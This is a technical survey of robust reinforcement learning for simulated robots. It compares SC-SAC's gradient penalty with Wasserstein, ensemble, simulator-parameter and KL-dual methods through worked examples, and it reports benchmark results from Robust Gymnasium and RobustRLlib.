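Each update differentiates the penalties that earlier updates subtracted, and near 0 those penalties are steeper than the square root. From x = 0.001, the nominal value is 0.032 and the SC-MDP value is 0, because the adversary can move the state to 0 and keep it there. The penalised updates converge to about −0.28. From x = 0.0001, they converge to a useless value below −30,000, although the rewards in this task add up to at most 1.

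Some other penalties preserve the contraction. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) subtracts a multiple of an estimated standard deviation from each action value. Its proof holds this penalty fixed, so the penalty cancels from the difference between the updates of two value functions. A gradient penalty would cancel too if the program computed it from a frozen critic and left it unchanged for many updates. The values would then converge for that fixed penalty, but this wouldn't establish that the whole procedure converges as the program refreshes the penalty.

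### What a smoothness restriction would repair

Suppose every critic during training has a gradient with Lipschitz constant at most H. With n coordinates, the penalised and exact updates then differ by at most γHnε²/2. If two critics differ by at most d, their penalised updates differ by at most

γ(d + Hnε²).

This is not quite a contraction, since the second term remains when d is small. But it prevents unlimited magnification, and repeated updates bring the critic to within about

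γHnε² / (2(1 − γ))

of the SC-MDP's value. For H = 2000, ε = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, this distance is 2.5 with one coordinate and 27 with eleven. Any error from fitting the restricted critic to its targets comes on top.

A true contraction needs a much stronger restriction. Suppose the 1-norm of the gradient of the difference between any two critics is at most C times d, their largest difference in value. The penalised updates then differ by at most γ(1 + εC)d. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.005, this guarantees a contraction only if C is below about 2. A disagreement of 50 between two critics that disappears over a tilt of 0.1 requires a C of at least 10. Lowering γ to 0.9 raises the limit on C to about 22 but gives distant rewards less weight.

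### Accurate values with inaccurate gradients

Debes and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments*, emphasise that a low temporal-difference error does not guarantee useful gradients, a point they take from earlier work by D'Oro and Jaskowski. They are concerned with the gradient with respect to the action, which the actor uses to improve. SC-SAC also depends on the gradient with respect to the state, so an error in either can cause it to go wrong.

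A critic with small errors in its values can still have large errors in its slope. If the critic is 0.01 too high at one state and 0.01 too low at another state 0.001 away, its average slope between them is wrong by 20. With ε = 0.005, a slope error of that size in one coordinate can change the penalty by 0.1, ten times the error in the values.

These errors do not average out, because the 1-norm adds absolute values. Suppose V is flat, but each of the hopper's 11 estimated slopes has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The average absolute error is about 8 per coordinate, so the average penalty is 0.44 instead of 0. The agent may therefore avoid regions where the critic is poorly trained, which could be sensible but has little to do with changes in mass or friction.

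The data also constrain some slopes much better than others. A hopper in a steady gait keeps passing through similar combinations of joint angles and velocities. The stored transitions show how V changes along these paths, but contain little information about combinations the gait never produces. The critic must extrapolate in those directions, and the maximum-norm ball gives them the same weight as the rest.

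Debes and Tuytelaars train the critic's action gradient as well as its values. They learn a one-step model of rewards and transitions and differentiate the Bellman target through it. Their update is a contraction when γκ < 1, where κ depends on how strongly the next state responds to the current state and action, and on how strongly the policy responds to the state. If the physics itself is very sensitive, the only remedy they see is to lower γ. The doubling example fails this kind of condition because its slope recursion has the factor 2γ ≈ 1.41, which is above 1.

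They also describe a version that trains the state gradient, which SC-SAC would need. They left it out of their main algorithm because it takes considerably more computation and is difficult in practice. Either version requires a learned model of the dynamics, and avoiding such a model was one of the reasons for using the penalty.

### Flat at the samples, steep in between

A gradient penalty applied only at sampled states can lead training to flatten the value function at those states and nowhere else. Suppose the sampled states are 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, and V(s) = 5 cos(200πs). At every sampled state, V is 5 and its slope is 0, so the average penalty is 0. Halfway between two sampled states, V is −5, so a shift of 0.005 from a sampled state lowers V by 10. Researchers who study image classifiers call a similar effect gradient masking.

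SC-SAC does not train its critic directly to be flat, so the actor is the more likely source of this problem. The actor can lower its penalty by adjusting how the action responds to the state at the stored states, and it may behave quite differently between them. The agent keeps collecting new states, which makes this pattern harder to maintain, but even a large replay pool covers little of the space. If each of 11 coordinates ranges from −1 to 1, filling the space takes about 2 × 10²⁵ balls of radius 0.005. A hopper visits a much smaller region, so the real coverage is better than this figure suggests.

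A direct test of the linear approximation is to evaluate the critic at several points inside the ball and compare the lowest result with the penalised value. In the cosine example, a single evaluation at the edge would reveal the error.

### Smaller radii and smoother critics

The simplest reply to these objections is to keep ε small. With ε = 0.005 instead of 0.05, the true loss at the top of the narrow peak falls from 2.5 to 0.025. On the side of the valley, the penalty is 0.2 and the true loss is 0.175, so the error falls from 1.6 to 0.025.

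The steep hopper example is also manageable at this radius. The hopper's value drops from 50 to 0 over a tilt of 0.1. A smooth curve that makes this drop and is flat at both ends needs an H of at least 20,000. On the curve with that smallest H, the penalty is 0 at the top of the drop. A tilt of 0.05 from there would lower the value by 25, but a tilt of 0.005 would lower it by only 0.25.

Bartl and colleagues justify the first-order formula only in the limit as the radius ε shrinks to zero, so it does not specify how small ε must be in practice. The designer also cannot choose ε for accuracy alone, because a very small ε makes the penalty accurate for shifts that may be too small to matter. The heavier object on the track already needed a radius of 0.02 at a force of 2, four times the radius that Kuang and colleagues use.

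Another option is to make the critic smoother by replacing its ReLU units with smooth ones. This gives the critic a finite H on any bounded region, though H may be large. Limiting the network's weights can reduce H. Kuang and colleagues also plot how close to linear their critic is near sampled states.

The difficulty is that the function the critic should fit may not be smooth. Take the penalised value of the narrow peak with ε = 0.05, which is

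−1000s² − 100|s|.

The penalty creates a kink at s = 0, where the slope jumps from 100 to −100. The exact minimum over the ball is the same function minus 2.5, so it has the same kink. Qi notes a similar problem in continuous time, where the value function itself may lose smoothness because the penalty contains a norm. Random transitions can smooth out such kinks, but a deterministic simulator has no random transitions. A smooth critic must then either bend sharply near the kink, which raises H, or fit it poorly.

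### Adding the curvature

A more ambitious reply is to include the next term in the expansion. Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, derives this term for Wasserstein sets of finite order above 1. For a state with one coordinate, the worst expected value is approximately

E[V] − ε (E[|V′|^q])^(1/q) + (ε²/2) E[V″ T²].

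T is the worst-case shift of each next state, to first order, scaled so that E[|T|ᵖ] = 1. The new term is therefore the average curvature, weighted towards the next states the adversary moves furthest. Bartl and colleagues had already obtained a second-order upper bound, and Sauldubois turns it into an exact expansion.

The conditions exclude the cases where the correction is needed most. The value function V must be strongly convex wherever the next state can land, and its slope there must stay away from zero. The top of a peak violates both conditions. The nominal distribution must also have no point masses, which rules out deterministic transitions.

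The formula can overshoot even on a convex function. In the valley at s = 0.02 with ε = 0.05, it gives 0.4 − 2.0 + 2.5 = 0.9, which is higher than the nominal value of 0.4, because the first-order shift of −0.05 moves the state past the bottom and up the other side. Minimising the quadratic approximation over the whole ball avoids this. It finds the bottom of the valley at s = 0 and gives the correct loss of 0.4. It also gives the correct loss on the peak, which is 2.5.

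Sauldubois found a similar ordering in a numerical test with a two-dimensional state. The linear approximation was far from the true worst case once the radius exceeded 0.25. An explicit second-order approximation remained good, and optimising the quadratic model was even more accurate but saved no computing time. The radius of 0.25 is specific to that test problem and doesn't indicate a suitable ε for a robot.

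Adding a second-order correction would not help SC-SAC as it stands, because the correction is zero inside every linear piece of a ReLU critic. With a smooth critic, the correction would be more sensitive to noise than the penalty. For example, a ripple of 0.01 sin(10000x) in the critic has a second derivative of up to a million. At ε = 0.005, the correction can reach 12.5 and the penalty 0.5, although the ripple's amplitude is only 0.01.

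## Solving the inner minimisation without linearising it

Several algorithms keep the search that the gradient penalty removes, running it over next states, learned models, simulator parameters or the single number in a dual formula. This avoids the linear approximation but introduces other approximations. All of these algorithms take more computation per update than SC-SAC's penalty, and most also need a learned model or a simulator with adjustable physics.

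### Moving the next state

Hou and colleagues turn the Wasserstein dual into an algorithm, Wasserstein Robust Advantage Actor-Critic (WRAAC). It searches for the moved state x and the multiplier λ together. For order 2, let the transport cost be ½‖x − s̃‖² and the budget ε²/2. Rewritten for rewards instead of costs, one update has five steps:

1. The agent takes action a in state s and observes the reward r and the next state s̃.
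2. The search for x starts near s̃ and repeats x ← x − b₁[∇V(x) + λ(x − s̃)].
3. The target is y = r + γ[V(x) + λ(½‖x − s̃‖² − ε²/2)].
4. The multiplier becomes λ + b₂(½‖x − s̃‖² − ε²/2), or 0 if that is negative.
5. The critic moves V(s) towards y. The actor makes a more likely if y exceeds V(s), and less likely otherwise.

Here b₁ and b₂ are step sizes. If the agent observes several next states for the same s and a, steps 3 and 4 use averages over them.

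For the narrow valley V(x) = 9.6 + 1000x², with s̃ = 0.02, ε = 0.005 and r = 3, the search at λ = 4,000 settles at x = 0.0133 and gives a target of 12.719. This x is 0.0067 from s̃, which exceeds ε, so λ rises until it reaches 6,000. There x is 0.015 and the target is 12.727, the exact worst case. Ordinary training would use a target of 12.900, and the gradient penalty would use 12.702.

Errors in the two searches push the target in opposite directions. Every λ gives a lower bound on the worst value, so a poor λ makes the target too low. Stopping the search for x early makes the target too high, because the search has not yet found the adversary's best move. When computing time is limited, spending it on the search for x is therefore the more cautious choice.

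The more sharply V curves, the harder it is to find x. If λ exceeds H, the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, step 2 has only one minimum to find. Otherwise there may be several, and Hou and colleagues recommend a small ε partly because it makes λ large. On the narrow peak 10 − 1000x², a search that starts exactly at the top never moves, because the slope there is zero. If it starts slightly to one side, x returns to the top when λ is above 2,000 and moves ever further away when λ is below that. With λ at exactly 2,000 and ε = 0.05, the dual gives the correct worst value of 7.5, but an adaptive λ will tend to oscillate around 2,000.

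The published algorithm needs corrections before anyone implements it. The step for λ has the wrong sign, in addition to the sign error in the formula for the move. With the wrong sign on the λ step, moves that exceed the budget lower λ, which makes them even longer. The stated step sizes also make the search for x the slowest part and the actor the fastest. Convergence theory for nested updates requires the reverse, because the inner search has to settle before the outer parts change.

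Hou and colleagues suggest using a single action and a single next state per update. This speeds up training but gives up the shared budget, since λ is then adjusted to one sample at a time. In their experiment, they set λ to 5 at the start of every transition.

The experiment compared WRAAC with A2C, the ordinary version of the same algorithm, on Cart-Pole, which has four state coordinates and two actions. Each policy ran 100 times in each changed environment. WRAAC kept the pole up longer when the pushing force was far above its default of 10, for example at 100, and did about as well as A2C after small changes. When the pole's mass exceeded 1.25, against a default of 0.1, both policies failed quickly. The search for x started 3 units from s̃, outside the average limit ε, which is √6 ≈ 2.45 with the budget used. Hou and colleagues used their knowledge of the task to choose the starting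 direction, which lay in the two velocities. This is thin evidence that the method would work for robots with many joints, where nobody may know a good starting direction.

Their contraction proof covers continuous state spaces, provided they are compact and some continuity conditions hold. Under the same conditions, some deterministic policy is optimal. Neither result covers a neural-network critic with an unfinished search for the inner minimum.

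### Nearby next states from learned models

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy using only a fixed dataset. In *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) consider a designer who has a little data from the target robot and much more from a source with different dynamics, such as a simulator. Their algorithm, DROCO, applies the ordinary update to target data and a worst-case update to source data.

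In theory, the worst-case update takes the lowest value in a state ball around the source's next state. If the ball is wide enough to contain the target robot's next states, the resulting values cannot be too high. But a large gap between source and target would then require a very large ball. In practice, DROCO trains an ensemble of N networks on the target data, each of which predicts a next state s′ᵢ for the source's state and action. The target is

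r + γ[(1 − β) V(s′) + β min over i of V(s′ᵢ)],

where s′ is the next state in the source data. With β = 1, only the lowest prediction counts. Qiao and colleagues found that values of β up to 1 worked for most tasks, and on one hopper dataset 0.1 was best. They conclude that the plain minimum more often makes values too low than too high. They also use the Huber loss, which grows linearly instead of quadratically for large errors, so that a few bad targets do not dominate training.

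Some of that pessimism comes from ordinary randomness rather than changed physics. Suppose all the models are correct and the value of the next state varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of five independent draws is then on average 1.16 below the mean, and this gap widens as N grows.

The theory has two weak points. First, Qiao and colleagues claim that the state ball is equivalent to a Wasserstein set of order 1, which the cliff example contradicts. Their proof overlooks the shared budget and the need for convexity, and their guarantee for deployment under changed dynamics relies on the same equivalence. Second, their bound on how far the ensemble's minimum can overestimate the value requires the total variation distance between the learned and true kernels to be below ½. In a deterministic simulator, this condition fails for any model that predicts a continuous distribution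 of next states, because the distance is then 1, the maximum, however accurate the model is. The contraction result is sound but covers only finite sets of states and actions.

The main experiment used four simulated robots (half-cheetah, hopper, walker and ant), with four levels of data quality for each. The target data were 10% samples of D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. The source robots had joints that could barely rotate. On D4RL's scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. DROCO averaged 69.1 over the 16 datasets, with five training runs on each, while the best of six baselines, OTDF, averaged 60.6. DROCO had the highest score on nine datasets.

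Those scores come from the unmodified target robot, so they measure how well DROCO handles mismatched training data. Qiao and colleagues also changed the dynamics at test time and reported the percentage drop in score. The next table converts their results for the half-cheetah with expert data into scores. IGDF is another baseline.

| Test on the half-cheetah | DROCO | OTDF | IGDF |
|---|---|---|---|
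| No change | 67.4 | 79.6 | 47.6 |
| Mildly restricted joints | 54.4 | below 40 | below 24 |
| Mildly altered body shape | 39.0 | 29.9 | 10.0 |
| Adversary moves each next state by up to 0.2 | 41.9 | 21.0 | 7.6 |

DROCO did worse than OTDF without a change and better under every change, which is the trade-off expected of a robust method. The last test resembles DROCO's training objective, so the changes to joints and body shape are better evidence of its robustness.

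### The worst member of an ensemble

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, also train an ensemble on offline data, but they treat its members as an uncertainty set of kernels. Their algorithm, RRPI, computes a target with each member and keeps the lowest:

r + γ min over i of E[α log E exp(Q(s′, a′)/α)].

The outer expectation is over next states s′ from member i, and the inner one is over actions a′ from the previous policy. The logarithm gives a soft maximum, which approaches the highest Q as α shrinks. This soft maximum is the best value a new policy can reach at s′, minus α times its KL divergence from the previous policy. Unlike DROCO, RRPI takes the minimum over expected values, so with enough samples it does not treat a bad next state drawn by chance as the worst case.

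When solved exactly, each round of this procedure cannot lower the worst-case return. The new policy maximises the worst-case return minus the KL penalty. Keeping the old policy would incur no penalty and give the old return, so the new policy's penalised return is at least that high. The penalty is never negative, so the new policy's worst-case return without it is also at least that high. The proof requires exact values and an exact optimum in every round, which neural networks do not provide. The update can choose a different member at every state and action, so the uncertainty set is rectangular and contains every combination of members.

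The ensemble mainly represents ignorance of the dynamics, not later changes in them. If a robot becomes heavier after training, its new dynamics may lie outside the ensemble, even if every member models the original robot accurately.

Lin and colleagues tested RRPI on 18 D4RL datasets, six each for the half-cheetah, hopper and walker, with four training runs per dataset. RRPI's average score was 89.1. The closest of the seven baselines was PMDB, which optimises a low percentile of performance over possible models and averaged 88.2. RRPI beat PMDB on 11 datasets, but on only one of the six half-cheetah datasets. Its entire lead in the average comes from one walker dataset, where RRPI scored 96.4 and PMDB scored 79.9. Across the other 17 datasets, PMDB is ahead by a negligible margin.

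The ablation, in which Lin and colleagues replaced the worst member with a randomly chosen one, is more informative. The score fell on every dataset, by a median of about 10% and by up to 72%, and results varied more between runs. Taking the worst member therefore helps with offline training, but none of these tests changed the robot's physics.

### Changing the simulator's parameters

WR²L, the algorithm of Abdullah and colleagues, searches for the worst physical parameters φ, such as link densities, joint damping and floor friction. It can vary 11 parameters for the hopper and 21 for the half-cheetah. φ stays fixed throughout a run.

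A Wasserstein constraint keeps φ near its training value φ₀. Requiring it at every state and action would give infinitely many constraints, so Abdullah and colleagues limit the average squared order-2 distance to ε. Near φ₀ this average is roughly ½(φ − φ₀)ᵀK(φ − φ₀), where K is its matrix of second derivatives. If g is the gradient of the return with respect to φ, the worst parameters under a linear approximation of the return are

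φ₀ − √(2ε / (gᵀK⁻¹g)) K⁻¹g.

Suppose two parameters both have a gradient of 2, K is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and ε = 0.1. The formula lowers the first parameter by 0.1 and the second by 0.4. An equal change in either parameter has the same effect on the return, but changing the second shifts the next states less and so uses less of the budget. The algorithm takes a step towards this point, estimates g again at the new parameters, and repeats. It then trains the policy with PPO under the parameters it found.

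WR²L therefore linearises the return in a few physical parameters rather than the value function in every state coordinate. It also replaces the true Wasserstein constraint with a quadratic approximation, which may be inaccurate far from φ₀.

Most simulators do not supply the gradient g, so Abdullah and colleagues use a zeroth-order method, which needs only the returns of complete runs. They add random noise ξ with variance σ² to the parameters, run the policy, and average ξ × return / σ² over many runs. Runs with higher returns move the estimate further towards their ξ. The average estimates the slope of the return after smoothing over parameter changes of about size σ. This smoothing is useful if the return drops abruptly where the robot starts to fall. The algorithm estimates K in a similar way, once before training.

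The average constraint uses states and actions from a policy that acts at random, but a trained policy may behave very differently. For the object on the track, random forces spread evenly between −4 and 4 have a mean square of 5.3, while a constant force of 4 has a mean square of 16. Under a policy that always pushes with a force of 4, an error in the mass therefore shifts the next states three times as much, in mean square, as the constraint accounts for. The search is also local, and the uncertainty set is not rectangular because φ is the same in every state, so the algorithm is not guaranteed to find the worst parameters in the set.

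### Exact duals with generated next states

The KL dual needs to know how widely the next states spread, and one stored sample does not show that. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, add a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate random samples resembling its training data. Their method is an offline version of SAC with a KL uncertainty set of radius ρ. An update built from the dual has these steps:

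1. Draw a stored transition (s, a, r, s′) from the dataset.
2. Generate m possible next states s′₁, …, s′ₘ for s and a.
3. Sample an action a′ᵢ at each one and compute vᵢ = Q(s′ᵢ, a′ᵢ) − α log π(a′ᵢ | s′ᵢ).
4. Obtain the dual variable η from a function η(s, a).
5. Set y = r + γ[−η log((1/m) Σ exp(−vᵢ/η)) − ηρ].
6. Move the critic towards y, then update the actor as in SAC, with the robust Q in place of the ordinary one.

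Suppose that, as in the earlier comparison of uncertainty sets, nine of the ten generated next states have value 10 and one has value 0. For ρ = 0.1 the worst-case value is again 7.43, at η ≈ 8.8, so with r = 3 the target is 10.36, compared with an ordinary target of 11.91. If the function returns η = 5 instead, the target is 9.96, since a poor η, like a poor λ, only makes the target lower.

Cui and colleagues train one function, η(s, a), to maximise the average of the dual over the whole dataset. This avoids a separate search for the best η at every update, which is the main way the method reduces computation. If the function could take any value at each state and action, it would give the same η as the separate searches, but a network of limited size only approximates this solution. The researchers report that training took over 80% less time than with RFQI, an earlier robust offline method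 that uses total variation sets.

A small m makes the agent too optimistic. If a bad outcome has probability 0.1, five generated next states miss it 59% of the time, and the best dual value for that sample is then 10, which makes no allowance for anything worse. More generally, the logarithm of a sample average is too low on average, and the minus sign in front of it makes the estimated value too high.

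If the training environment is deterministic, any spread among the states the generative model produces comes from the model's imperfections or from gaps in the data. A policy trained on this spread may still withstand a heavier torso, but the KL radius does not measure how much extra weight it can handle.

Cui and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge and that the policy approaches the robust optimum, but they assume a finite set of actions. Motor torques are continuous, so the theory does not cover their experiments, which compared the method with baselines including SAC and RFQI on five continuous-control tasks. Under common perturbations, the method's average reward was up to 9.8 times that of SAC. This is the largest ratio they found, and it is a poor guide to the typical gain because a ratio can be high simply when the baseline nearly fails.

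Huang and colleagues also combine their four duals with a generative model. The KL and chi-square formulas apply a logarithm or a square root to an average, so estimating them requires several next states for each state and action. The total variation and Wasserstein formulas are plain averages once their dual variable is fixed. If that variable comes from a learned function of s and a, one stored next state gives an unbiased estimate, and the generative model is not strictly necessary. However, total variation also requires the lowest value in the whole state space, and the Wasserstein formula requires a search for the moved state, as in WRAAC.

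The same idea would address WRAAC's problem with single samples. A learned function λ(s, a) would let all the next states that can follow s and a share one budget again, even if the agent sees each of them only once. The function would have to generalise well between similar states, since a robot with a continuous state space rarely returns to exactly the same state.

### Following the gradient of the worst-case return

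Policy-gradient methods improve the worst-case return directly. Let P* be the worst kernel for the current policy and assume that no other kernel is equally bad. After a small change in the policy, the adversary may prefer a slightly different kernel, but this affects the return only to second order. The gradient of the worst-case return is therefore the ordinary policy gradient under P*:

E[Σ γᵗ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) Q(sₜ, aₜ)], with states drawn from P*.

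Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights and Q is the robust action value. If several kernels give the same lowest return, the worst-case return can have a kink, where it has no single gradient.

For a Wasserstein set, one can sample from P* by letting the simulator produce s̃, replacing it with the adversary's state x and continuing the run from there. This requires x to be physically possible and the simulator to be able to start from any state. WRAAC continues from s̃ instead, so its actor learns mostly in states that the nominal kernel visits. SC-SAC collects its data the same way.

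The difference can be large. In the two-state hopper, the discounted time spent upright is 50.3 steps under the nominal kernel and 16.8 under the worst one. If the robot stumbles only after an adverse shift, an actor trained on nominal runs gets almost no training data on recovery, even when the critic's values are exact.

The methods compare as follows.

| Method | Uncertainty set | Inner solver | Simulator or model needed | Remaining approximation |
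|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRAAC | Wasserstein, finite order | Gradient steps on the moved state and λ | Neither | Unfinished or local search; budget not shared with single samples |
| DROCO | State ball in theory, ensemble predictions in practice | Lowest value among N predictions | Ensemble trained on target data | A few samples stand in for the ball |
| RRPI | Combinations of ensemble members | Lowest target among the members | Ensemble trained on offline data | Covers ignorance better than later changes |
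| WR²L | Simulator parameters within an average Wasserstein limit | Zeroth-order gradient and a closed-form step | Simulator with adjustable physics | Local search; quadratic constraint measured under random actions |
| DR-SAC | KL | Dual with a learned η(s, a) | Generative model of next states | Model error; finite samples inside a logarithm |
| Duals of Huang and colleagues | Total variation, KL, chi-square, Wasserstein of order 1 | One-number dual, plus a search over states for some sets | Generative model of next states | Model error and any unfinished search |
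| Wasserstein policy gradient | Wasserstein | Search for the moved state at every step of a run | Simulator that can start from any state | Inexact worst kernel; possible ties |

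## What the experiments show

Kuang and colleagues tested the gradient penalty in 2021 on four robots in the MuJoCo simulator: the hopper, the half-cheetah, Walker2d and an inverted double pendulum, in which a cart balances two jointed poles. Training lasted 200,000 steps for the pendulum and a million for each of the others. The settings for SC-SAC and ordinary SAC differed only in the penalty. Both trained on the unmodified robots, and the mass or friction changed only at test time.

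Each point on Kuang and colleagues' graphs averages 160 episodes from only five training runs. They drew four policies at random from the last ten epochs of each run and ran each policy eight times. Policies from the end of the same run are probably very similar, so the effective sample size is closer to 5 than to 160. If returns had a standard deviation of 300 between runs and 500 between episodes, for example, variation between runs would contribute about 134 to the standard error and variation between episodes about 40. Running more episodes would reduce only the contribution from episodes.

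### Changed mass and friction

SC-SAC kept more of its return than SAC as mass and friction moved away from their training values. Kuang and colleagues show this in graphs but give no table of the returns.

They also drew the mass and friction from normal distributions centred on the training values and cut off at three standard deviations, and ran 100,000 evaluations per task.

| Robot | Standard deviation of mass | Standard deviation of friction |
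|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20% | 10% |
| Walker2d | 10% | 20% |
| Half-cheetah | 10% | 30% |
| Inverted double pendulum | 20% | 30% |

On the first three robots, SC-SAC's returns were more concentrated at high values. On the pendulum, the two algorithms did about equally well because only extreme changes harmed either of them. About two thirds of the draws fall within one standard deviation, so this test mostly measures performance under moderate changes. Kuang and colleagues chose the spreads after seeing the earlier graphs, which kept the test from being too easy but made its result less independent of the first one.

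### Other robust methods

PR-SAC combines SAC with the probabilistic adversary of Tessler and colleagues, which takes over the robot's action 10% of the time. SC-SAC had higher average returns than PR-SAC in most tasks. Part of this gap already existed on the unmodified robots, where PR-SAC did worse than SAC on several and SC-SAC almost matched SAC on all four. Kuang and colleagues tuned ε for SC-SAC on the hopper but left PR-SAC at the settings from its original implementation. A lower takeover probability might have narrowed the gap.

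The domain randomisation baselines were two versions of SAC, one trained with random masses and the other with random friction, using the same ranges as in the tests. Each version performed well when the parameter it had trained on varied, and poorly when the other did. SC-SAC performed well in both cases without having trained on either variation. This is good evidence that the penalty can help when a designer fails to randomise a parameter that later varies. It does not show that the penalty beats domain randomisation in general, because no version randomised mass and friction together, as a designer worried about both would do.

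### The critic, the actor and the radius

SC-SAC penalises both the critic's target and the actor's objective. Kuang and colleagues trained versions with only one of the two penalties and concluded that both contribute to robustness.

They also compared ε = 0.001, 0.003, 0.005, 0.007 and 0.01. Results changed little between 0.001 and 0.005, but at 0.01 the penalty lowered returns even on the unmodified robot. They chose 0.005 based on the hopper and used it for all four robots. This is only a factor of two below the value that lowered returns.

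The results barely change between 0.001 and 0.005, which is a little surprising for a worst-case method, since the adversary can move the state five times as far at 0.005. Perhaps a slight preference for flatter regions is enough to decide between gaits of nearly equal value, and a stronger preference adds little.

On an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, 1,000 training steps on the hopper took 17.3 seconds with SAC and 22.8 seconds with SC-SAC. Averaged over the four robots, the penalty increased training time by about 32%. At these speeds, a million-step run on the hopper takes 4.8 hours with SAC and 6.3 hours with SC-SAC.

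### A plot of one state

To support the linear approximation, Kuang and colleagues plotted the critic of an ordinary SAC agent around one randomly chosen state, across a plane spanned by two perpendicular directions. They did this once for a deterministic policy and once averaging over 1,000 random draws of the action. They report that the critic is close to linear for small ε.

Testing the approximation at one state is very weak evidence that it holds. If it failed at half of all states, a test at one random state would still pass half the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence would take 59 random states with no failures.

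Plotting only two directions is also a limitation, because the worst shift usually lies at a corner of the ball, and a random plane through the centre will almost certainly miss that corner when the state has 11 coordinates. The formula in the caption also keeps the action that the policy chose at the original state. If the plot follows this formula, it shows how Q changes with the action fixed and leaves out the policy's response to the shifted state.

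### Worst case or ordinary smoothing

SC-SAC's advantage over SAC has at least two possible explanations. The penalty may work as intended, by approximating the worst nearby state and steering the agent away from places where a small shift would hurt its performance. Or it may act as a general regulariser, favouring smoother behaviour that carries over better to unfamiliar conditions of any kind. The experiments cannot separate these explanations because both predict that SC-SAC will do better when mass or friction changes.

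Gradient penalties also have uses unrelated to worst-case dynamics. *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Penalty and Constraint Relaxation* (2022) penalises the critic's gradient with respect to the action to prevent offline training from breaking down. The penalty applies only at every fifth training step and when the gradient's norm exceeds 1. It worked about equally well when computed at actions from the policy, from the dataset or chosen at random.

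The size of the test changes also counts against the worst-case explanation. On the frictionless track, making the object 60% heavier shifts its next velocity by 0.0375 at a force of 2, which is 7.5 times a radius of 0.005. The size of the hopper's shift depends on how its coordinates are scaled, but a 60% change in mass probably puts that shift well outside the ball too. If so, the guarantee doesn't explain the benefit, because it covers only shifts inside the ball.

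*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that smoothness over states does not guarantee robustness to changed dynamics, since the agent chooses its action before the disturbance happens. A smooth policy alone may therefore not be enough, though smoothness can still help in practice.

A more informative experiment would compare the penalty with a thorough search of the state ball at the same radius. Kuang and colleagues did not run this comparison because they thought the search required too much computation, but the amount seems manageable for a single study. The penalty adds about 5.4 milliseconds to each training step on the hopper and needs one gradient, while a ten-step search needs about ten. If the search adds ten times as much time, a million-step run would take about 20 hours on the same card. Averaging over several actions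 at each point would take longer.

The comparison would be most useful at ε = 0.01, where SC-SAC starts to do badly. If the exact search still worked there, the linear approximation would likely be the cause. If the exact search also failed, the ball would probably be too large. At ε = 0.001, the two methods may be too similar to tell apart.

Equal results would not rule out the smoothing explanation, because an exact search also favours flat regions. The experiment therefore needs a third group of agents whose critics are equally smooth for another reason, such as a gradient penalty in the critic's own loss. If those agents performed just as well with a heavier torso, the worst-case calculation would be unnecessary.

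### Robust Gymnasium

Since 2021, researchers have built shared benchmarks so that robust algorithms can be judged on tests their own designers didn't choose. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes more than 60 tasks, from simple games to humanoid robots. Users can make random or adversarial changes to the observations, rewards, actions or physics, either at every step or occasionally.

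The benchmark has two test settings. In the post-training setting, the disturbance appears only after training ends, as in the experiments of Kuang and colleagues. In the in-training setting, the agent also experiences the disturbance while it learns. Only the post-training setting tests whether a policy can handle a change it did not encounter in training. On the half-cheetah, noise in the observations or actions harmed PPO's performance much more in the post-training setting than in the in-training setting.

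Gu and colleagues give little evidence about how robust algorithms perform under changed physics. They tested only one such algorithm, OMPO, on the four-legged Ant with varying gravity and wind, and on a hopper whose torso and foot changed length. Its performance fell significantly on both, even though these were in-training tests. None of their baselines uses a gradient penalty like SC-SAC's.

One side result is relevant to the smoothing question. PCRPO, an algorithm for tasks with safety limits, performed better on Walker2d when trained with disturbances than without them. PPO also seemed to benefit from noisy rewards during training in some tests. Disturbances can evidently improve learning in ways unrelated to preparing for a particular change.

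### RobustRLlib

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published a much larger comparison alongside their library. Its main part tests 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms on 220 altered versions of tasks in locomotion, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control. Smaller tests on individual and combined disturbances bring the total to 273. Each algorithm had five training runs, and each trained policy ran for 20 episodes per condition.

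Of the 220 conditions, 212 change something physical, such as gravity, body shape, friction, wind or motor strength. The other eight alter the agent's actions in a maze. The conditions fall into four levels, from Q1 (mild) to Q4 (severe). The figures in the examples below are changes from the training value, except for wind, where they are forces.

| Task and quantity | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
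| Hopper, gravity | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% | ±40% |
| Reaching arm, motor strength | −60% | −80% | −90% | +100% |
| Racing car, surface friction | ±10% | +20% | −20% | −30%, −40% |
| Lunar lander, wind (newtons) | 5, 10 | 15 | 20 | 25, 30 |

The levels are only roughly comparable between tasks. At Q1, the reaching arm has 40% of its motor strength, while the hopper never has less than 60%, even at Q4. For the racing car, Q2 and Q3 are both 20% away from normal friction.

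Robust algorithms scored higher on average than standard ones at all four levels of change to the task, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at Q1 to 5.1 at Q4, where the changes were largest. A score of 100 is roughly that of a good policy on the unmodified task. Both groups scored lower as the changes grew.

### How much comes from the base learner

Most robust algorithms modify an existing one, and some start from a stronger base than others. Chen and colleagues therefore report a robust algorithm's score minus its base's score, and also its score minus the average of all six standard algorithms. The brackets give 95% intervals.

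| Type of robust algorithm | Gain over its own base | Gain over the standard average | Algorithms compared with their base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | 5.5 [2.8, 8.3] | 9.5 | 3 |
| Online, altered training environment | 6.6 [3.8, 9.6] | 9.6 | 2 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 3.8 [0.8, 6.4] | 2.9 | 1 |
| Offline, altered data | −0.1 [−2.7, 2.1] | 7.6 | 1 |
| Offline, generated next states | 2.5 [−0.3, 4.9] | 9.8 | 3 |

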